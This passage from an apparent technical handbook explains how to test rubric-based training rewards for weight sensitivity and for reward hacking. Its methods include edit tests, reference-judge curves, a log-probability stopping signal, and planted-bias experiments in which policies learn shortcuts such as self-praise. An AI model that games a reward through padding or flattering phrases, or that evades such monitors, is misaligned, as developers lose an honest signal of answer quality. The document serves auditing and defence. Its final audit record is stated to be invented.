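| Original weight | First-order index | Total index |
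|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.39, so interactions account for 61% of the variance. B wins only when several weights move against A together. But the size of A's lead has no interactions, because it is a sum in which each weight appears once. An analyst who measured only the lead would therefore miss the interactions that affect the ranking.

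### The bicarbonate answers again

The same calculation works for the four bicarbonate answers from the first section. Answer B recommends the whole 780 mEq at once and scores 11 points, while answer C has the right dose and scores 10. If all seven weights vary by up to 20%, B and C swap ranks in 17.2% of draws. The other five pairs never swap. B's advantage, originally +0.13, turns negative in 9.2% of draws, and C's, originally only −0.04, turns positive in 31.5%.

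The reversal rate averages only 2.9% over all six pairs, but the one unstable pair matters most to a patient. The average is also low partly because two of the pairs can't reverse under any positive weights. Results should therefore include a separate rate for pairs in which each answer meets a criterion the other misses, and someone should read the pairs that reverse most often.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. The dangerous answer, B, still beats C, which has the right dose, in 83% of draws. Changing the aggregation rule would fix this rubric, but narrowing the disagreement about weights would not. If each draw also chooses, with equal probability, between the plain sum and the earlier gate on the dose, C beats B in 59% of draws, and the choice of rule has a first-order index of 0.71. As in the handbook's first analysis, the most useful disagreement to settle here is how to combine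 the scores.

### How wide should the ranges be?

The 20% in these examples is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. For the rubric with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1:

| Each weight varies by up to | B overtakes A in |
|---|---|
| 5% | No draws |
| 10% | 0.01% of draws |
| 20% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 30.7% |

A developer who tried several ranges and reported only the 10% result could call the ranking almost perfectly stable. The developer should therefore base the ranges on real disagreement about the weights and set them before looking at any results.

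One source of reasonable weights is the importance labels discussed earlier. If the four criteria were labelled Essential, Important, Important and Optional, the values that Gunjal and colleagues used would give A 1.3 points and B 1.4, so B would win under a scheme already used in training. A 20% range around the original weights excludes this scheme, because the scheme makes the third criterion worth 70% of the first instead of 40%.

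Another source of weights is a panel of experts. The handbook's analysis picks one expert at random and uses all of that person's weights together. This is better than drawing each weight separately from the range between the panel's highest and lowest values, which produces many combinations that nobody proposed. Averaging the experts' weights first is worse still. Suppose half a panel of doctors choose 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the other half choose 4, 4, 3 and 1. The first half's weights put A ahead by 6 to 5, and the second half's put B ahead by 7 to 5. The average weights put B ahead by 6 to 5.5, and varying them slightly would suggest mild uncertainty about the ranking when the panel is evenly split.

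The range of weights tested can also be too wide. Equal weights are a popular stress test, but Yang and colleagues give an example in which equal weights rank an answer with the wrong capital of France above the correct one, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Nobody who cares about accuracy would defend that result, so it is little help in judging whether the ranking survives reasonable weights. Reporting such a test separately is more useful than including it in the average.

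A 2026 audit shows how the choice of range affects the published uncertainty. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. It gives policy 60% of the weight, supporting conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and civil society involvement 10%. The audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, and geometric averages changed it the most, especially when combined with equal weights.

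The published rank intervals nevertheless use only the 15 versions with linear scaling and arithmetic averages, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank among those 15. Some are still wide. China, ranked 42nd, has an interval of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, has an interval of 48th to 79th. Among the linear versions, about 65% of countries moved by 10 places or fewer.

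Adeleke and colleagues explain what they left out, and argue that the linear versions are easier to interpret and match the index's own method. That is a fair reason if everyone accepts that a strong score in one area can make up for a weak one in another, but this is often disputed. A reader who sees only the table of intervals would also not know that the most disruptive option is missing. The handbook takes a better approach by publishing one analysis with the aggregation rule left open and another with it fixed, so readers can see how much of the stability depends on agreeing to that rule.

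### From stable rankings to stable training

Stored verdicts cover only answers from the policy as it was when they were saved. With further training, the policy may write answers that make different trade-offs, and the weights may matter much more for those. In the earlier example with three styles of answer, a small change in weight switched the best style, but a stored sample containing only balanced answers would not have shown this.

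One partial remedy is to test hypothetical answers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* defines failure score retention as the largest share of the score that an answer can keep if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. A core criterion is one that a panel of experts endorses as necessary. If only the first criterion in the small example is core, failure score retention is 6/11, or 55%. If each weight can vary by 20% in either direction, it ranges from 44% to 64%. The rubric might therefore give nearly two thirds of the full reward to an answer that fails only the core criterion, even if no current answer does so.

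Conversely, many pairs may reverse with little effect on the trained model, because updates from different prompts can cancel out. The test also doesn't check the judge's verdicts, and it can't detect a fault that no criterion covers. A low reversal rate therefore makes the exact weights less of a concern, but it doesn't show that the reward can be trusted.

A developer has to retrain the model to find out whether the weights change what it learns. A reasonable plan would use the original weights and the three alternatives from the edges of the agreed range that reversed the most pairs in the stored test. Each setting needs at least three runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), so the plan requires at least twelve runs. A smaller model or shorter runs would take less compute, but the results might not carry over to the full-sized model.

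Each setting needs repeated runs because training can vary a great deal under identical weights, as it did in the two equal-weight runs of the flowchart experiment. With three runs per setting, the difference between two settings' averages must be at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting smaller differences takes more runs. Testing several criteria also raises the chance of a false positive, so the developer should decide beforehand which ones matter most.

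The comparison should use each criterion's pass rate rather than the total score. The developer should also repeat the stored-verdict test on answers from each of the new models. If the reversal rate was 3% before training and is 20% afterwards, the policy now produces answers whose rankings depend more on the choice of weights, and the original test result no longer applies to it.

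## How do you audit a rubric reward for gaming?

Recalculating scores under other weights doesn't check whether the judge's verdicts are right or whether the rubric lists everything that matters. A model can exploit mistakes in either, so an audit needs more checks. The procedure below combines checks from several studies, none of which ran them all. It starts before training, when a bad rubric is still easy to fix, and leaves the most demanding checks for the finished model.

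### Before training: count the weight, then edit some answers

The easiest check is to sort the criteria by type and add up the weight of each type, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they found 90% of the weight on presence-based criteria. This takes one short model call per criterion and a person to read a sample of the labels. Weight concentrated in one type is a reason for concern, but it doesn't reliably predict whether training will make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical and writing rubrics both had about 30 criteria per prompt with positive weights, yet training on the weighted sum made answers less appropriate in medicine and more appropriate in writing.

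Editing answers is more informative. The same study took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, changed each one in a specific way and measured how the reward moved. These are the average changes, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
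| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item should gain about 6 points. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming an item. ProRubric's failure conditions also penalize the needless test. Under ProRubric, the estimated gain from naming an item is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.5, so the true gain could be zero.

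The table also shows that none of these rewards penalizes dropping the key advice enough. The score falls by at most 2.2 points. The untrained model's answers may often have failed the relevant criterion already, or other sentences may have implied the same advice. Either way, a developer should put a gate on that criterion or rewrite it before training.

The harmless rewording is meant to measure the judge's noise, but random noise would average out to about zero over 300 cases. The steady gain of 1 point suggests that the judge scores edited text slightly higher, so it makes sense to compare the other edits with the rewording. Measured that way, dropping the key advice lowers the weighted-sum score by about 2 points.

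With six edited versions of each original, there are 2,100 answers to grade, about as many as the training run graded in four of its 300 updates. The test's main weakness is that it covers only the edits someone thinks of. These six imitated the habits of policies already trained on such rubrics, and a developer with a new kind of rubric won't yet know what habits policies will learn from it. An attacking model like the one *Rubric Armor* used can suggest more edits.

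The test also can't predict how much harm training will do. Adding relevant material that nobody asked for raised the weighted-sum reward in all four subjects, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. But after training, writing improved, and science lost more appropriateness than dialogue, even though the added material had raised the reward least in science.

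Edits can also test a single criterion, as the study did for its extra criterion on focus and fit. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 81.7% after an edit that added rubric terms and to 80.5% after one that inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation. Deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, close to the 56.3% for harmless rewording. The criterion therefore penalizes padding and bad advice but not missing advice. It may also discourage useful detail. When a stronger judge reviewed a sample of the criterion's failures on answers with added detail, it found 67.3% of them unwarranted.

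### During training: two curves and a stopping rule

The training reward nearly always rises, so it can't show when gaming begins. An auditor can have a reference judge grade answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and plot both scores, as *Rubric Dropout* did. A widening gap is a warning sign. In their main medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues made about 17,000 calls to their three reference judges, while the training judge graded about a million answers. Each reference call costs far more, but using one reference judge instead of three would cut the reference bill by two thirds.

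The developer should write the stopping rule before the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. One possible rule is to stop after three checks in a row without a gain of at least 0.005 over the best reference score so far, and to keep the best version. Here are the panel's scores for the two runs with the weak judge:

| Updates | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 |
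| 50 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.339 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.343 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 |

The rule would have stopped the medical run at update 400 and kept the version from update 350, which scores 0.02 higher than update 450. It would have stopped the science run at update 350 and kept the version from update 250, for a gain of only 0.005. Stopping early helps much more when the reference score collapses, as it did in the science run of *Rubric Dropout*. The threshold of 0.005 is arbitrary, and a developer can choose a better one by sampling and grading the same version of the model several times to see how much its score varies by chance.

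A reference judge that uses the training rubric can't detect damage to qualities the rubric leaves out, and that damage can come early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical runs and saved a version every 50 updates. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by update 50 and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at update 50 but ended at 35.3. The plot therefore needs another curve for criteria that the reward doesn't use, and the first few checks should come much sooner than update 50.

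### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes normally with how it writes when it can see the rubric. At each check:

1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric still in view, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
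3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answer, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Subtract, and average over all $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{cond}}_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.60 when the policy is given the rubric and −0.85 when it isn't. The gap is −0.25, so a typical token is $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ times as likely with the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. If the policy instead learns tricks that fool the judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

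This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. On medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score training achieved in the table above. Later versions scored between 0.79 and 0.83.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 updates of the reference reward in every run, while the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end. With the weak medical judge and policies of three sizes, the version where the gap peaked had a reference reward at most 0.13 points out of 100 below that of the best version. The version chosen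 by the training judge's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

Length doesn't seem to explain the signal. Answers grew most under the weak judges, the same runs in which the gap stopped closing.

Each check requires 3,000 sampled answers and two probability calculations per answer, but no calls to a judge. A developer could run it often and call the reference judges only when the gap stalls. But the check measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, not whether the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, yet the panel rated the resulting model below the original when it judged without the rubric.

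### Planting a bias to see whether anyone notices

It is hard to test a gaming detector on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a known bias in the reward. In their setup, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another looks for a single feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

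$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can see both parts, so they can watch the reward rise while the clean score stalls or falls.

They trained Qwen3-4B on health prompts and on instruction-following prompts, with four planted biases for each, and gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first update at which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature favored by the bias had become common among high-scoring answers. Because the thresholds for these two conditions are debatable, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds, took the most frequent date and reported the full range of dates.

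| Task | What the planted bias rewards | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Best detector | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Reassuring closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | Missed |
| Health | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
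| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares the feature's odds in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 updates. Gaming began sooner when successful answers already tended to have the feature, probably because training reinforced the feature along with success. Six runs can only suggest this pattern, but it is worrying because the shortcuts that look most like good work would appear first. Self-praise took more than 450 updates to appear in both tasks, so a short pilot run would have missed it.

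The detector is a language model agent that reads the training log. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different points and then narrows down when it started to spread quickly. The best version found all six cases and cost about 5 cents per run. Its estimates of when the shortcuts started to spread were off by 20 updates on average. General coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately. A simple monitor that read three answers at each of 16 points missed half of them, and showing it the scores didn't help.

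These are good results, but every run in the comparison contained gaming, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Real judges also have many overlapping biases, most of them subtler than a preference for the word "empower". And the agent was better at identifying when a shortcut began than at explaining it. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the best version attributed the gaming to the length of the answers, although it cited the right phrase as evidence. Someone should therefore read the answers before changing the reward.

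A person can use the same method without an agent. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for a candidate shortcut, counting how often it appears at widely spaced points in training, finding where the count rises, and then reading many answers from around that point. Comparing only the start of training with the end isn't enough. An early trial of the agent did that and dated one shortcut to update 631 instead of 116.

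Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal gaming either. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, the instruction model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of its unbiased counterpart. On HealthBench, though, the health model trained with that bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained one.

Developers could also plant a bias to test their own monitoring. This takes one extra training run, and a team that doesn't notice a bias it planted itself is unlikely to notice a real one.

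### After training: other criteria, other judges and people

An audit should start with held-out criteria, written by someone other than the rubric's author. If the developer has already used one set to decide when to stop training, the final test needs a new set, because the chosen version will score slightly too high on the old one. Writing these criteria takes expert time, and the audit will still miss any fault that neither they nor the rubric covers.

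Another useful check is whether judges disagree more after training than before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* graded answers against the physicians' criteria with two judges, one from the training judge's family and one from outside it. The related judge passed what the outside judge failed in 27.5% of verdicts for the untrained model, and in 44% to 46% for the models trained on the weighted sum. Training had evidently moved the answers towards what the training judge's family accepts.

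The next check is to show a judge answers from before and after training, without any rubric. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and only consistent choices should count. This can reveal faults the rubric omits, but the result depends on the judge's preferences. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether that made them better. An auditor who used only one judge would have concluded that training had either clearly helped or clearly hurt. It is safer to use at least two judges and to ask about focus, accuracy and completeness separately.

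### Are reference judges good enough?

An obvious objection is that the reference judges are language models too, so they may share the training judge's blind spots. Several studies have measured how well such judges agree with people:

- *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its training judge with two of the paper's authors on 664 verdicts and found 89.3% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76.
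- *LexRubric* (2026) compared a judge with three legal experts on answers to 50 legal tasks. Average agreement was 79.4%, with a kappa of 0.59.
- The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used had a macro-F1 of about 80 against experts, both for its single members and for its unanimous rejections.
- On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to the average physician's 0.65, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71.

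By the last measure, a good judge agrees with physicians about as well as another physician does. That partly answers the objection, but agreement is below average on the criteria about how complex a response should be, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.45 and physicians 0.57. Those criteria matter a great deal for spotting padded answers.

Adding more judges doesn't settle the matter, because language models agree with each other more than they agree with people. Each member of Mahmoud's panel matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same items. On a factual rubric, judges correlated with people 88% as strongly as people correlated with each other. On two subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric's wording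 without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. A unanimous panel is therefore decent evidence on factual criteria, such as whether an answer states the right dose, but much weaker evidence on subjective ones, such as whether its tone suits a frightened parent.

Mahmoud's experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which hadn't trained against a rubric judge. A judge could grade those answers accurately and still overrate answers from a model trained on a judge's scores. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* used answers from its own training run, but its annotators were also its authors.

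An audit should include expert labels on the trained model's answers, and on the original model's for comparison. If experts agree with the grader on about 80% of 300 verdicts, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. At two minutes per verdict, labeling takes an expert ten hours for each model. Experts should also compare some whole answers without a rubric, because checking verdicts can't reveal a missing criterion.

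### How outside auditors check an index

Index developers can ask for an outside audit. *Behind the numbers*, by Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker, explains that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits indices at the request of international organisations and others. The Commission counts over 100 such audits.

One of the most regular audits covers the Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports the fifteenth consecutive annual audit. The process checks the concepts behind the index, then the data, then the statistics, and ends with internal and external reviews. The index's publisher prints the audit as an appendix, so readers get the criticism along with the rankings.

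The auditors found 71 of the 78 indicators influential enough and named the other seven. Foreign investment inflows and productivity growth each explained less than 9% of the variation in their own part of the index. An indicator of how young a country's population is correlated at −0.76 with the overall index, so it moved in the opposite direction to nearly everything else, much like the acidosis criterion in the bicarbonate example. The auditors warned that this indicator makes rankings more sensitive to the weights and noted that it mainly benefits African countries. They suggested keeping it as context but left the decision to the developers. The audit also gives intervals for the ranks.

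These auditors aren't fully independent, because the developers invite them and had already adopted some of their suggestions before calculating the final rankings. The data checks look for extreme values, so they would probably miss small falsifications like those in Doing Business. Lagüera González and colleagues themselves call statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient.

A rubric developer could give an outside auditor the rubrics, the judge's instructions, the stored answers and verdicts, and access to saved versions of the model. The auditor would help most by using held-out criteria that the developer never sees. The auditor could publish the results and every failed check but keep those criteria private so they don't end up in the next training set.

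### An audit record

The record below uses made-up figures for an invented reward that trains a model to advise parents about fever in young children. It includes the failed first edit test and the judges' disagreement because a reader needs both to assess the decision in the last row.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Reward** | 2,000 prompts, 12 criteria each on average; weighted sum |
| **Who set the weights** | Two paediatricians: 5 for urgent-care advice, 1 to 3 for the rest |
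| **Judges** | Small model A for training; larger models B and C, from other companies, for reference |
| **Weight by type** | Presence 93%, absence 7% |
| **First edit test, 300 answers** | Name an item +6.1; drop urgent advice −1.0; add needless antibiotics +0.2; reword +0.4 |
| **Changes to the reward** | Gate on urgent-care advice; new criterion against needless treatment; absence now 16% of weight |
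| **Second edit test** | Name an item +3.8; drop urgent advice −21.5; add needless antibiotics −6.3; reword +0.5 |
| **Other weights (±20%)** | 4% of answer pairs change places, not counting pairs where one answer meets every criterion the other meets |
| **Stopping rule, set beforehand** | Check every 20 updates; stop after three checks without a gain of 0.01 from judge B; keep the best version |
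| **Training run** | Judge A: 0.41 at the start, 0.78 at update 240. Judge B: 0.38 at the start, 0.61 at update 180, 0.58 at update 240. Stopped at 240, kept 180 |
| **Self-internalization gap** | Closest to zero at update 200 |
| **Search of the training log** | One stock closing sentence in 4% of answers at update 20 and 37% at update 180 |
| **Held-out criteria, by a third paediatrician** | Met in 58% of cases before training, 66% after |
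| **Comparison without a rubric, 300 pairs** | Judge B prefers the trained model in 61% of decided pairs, judge C in 48% |
| **Experts** | Agree with judge B on 83% of 300 verdicts (±4 points); prefer the trained model in 33 of 50 pairs |
| **Not tested** | Follow-up questions, other languages, what parents do after reading the answer |
| **Decision** | No release. Remove the credit for the stock sentence, retrain with three seeds and repeat every check |
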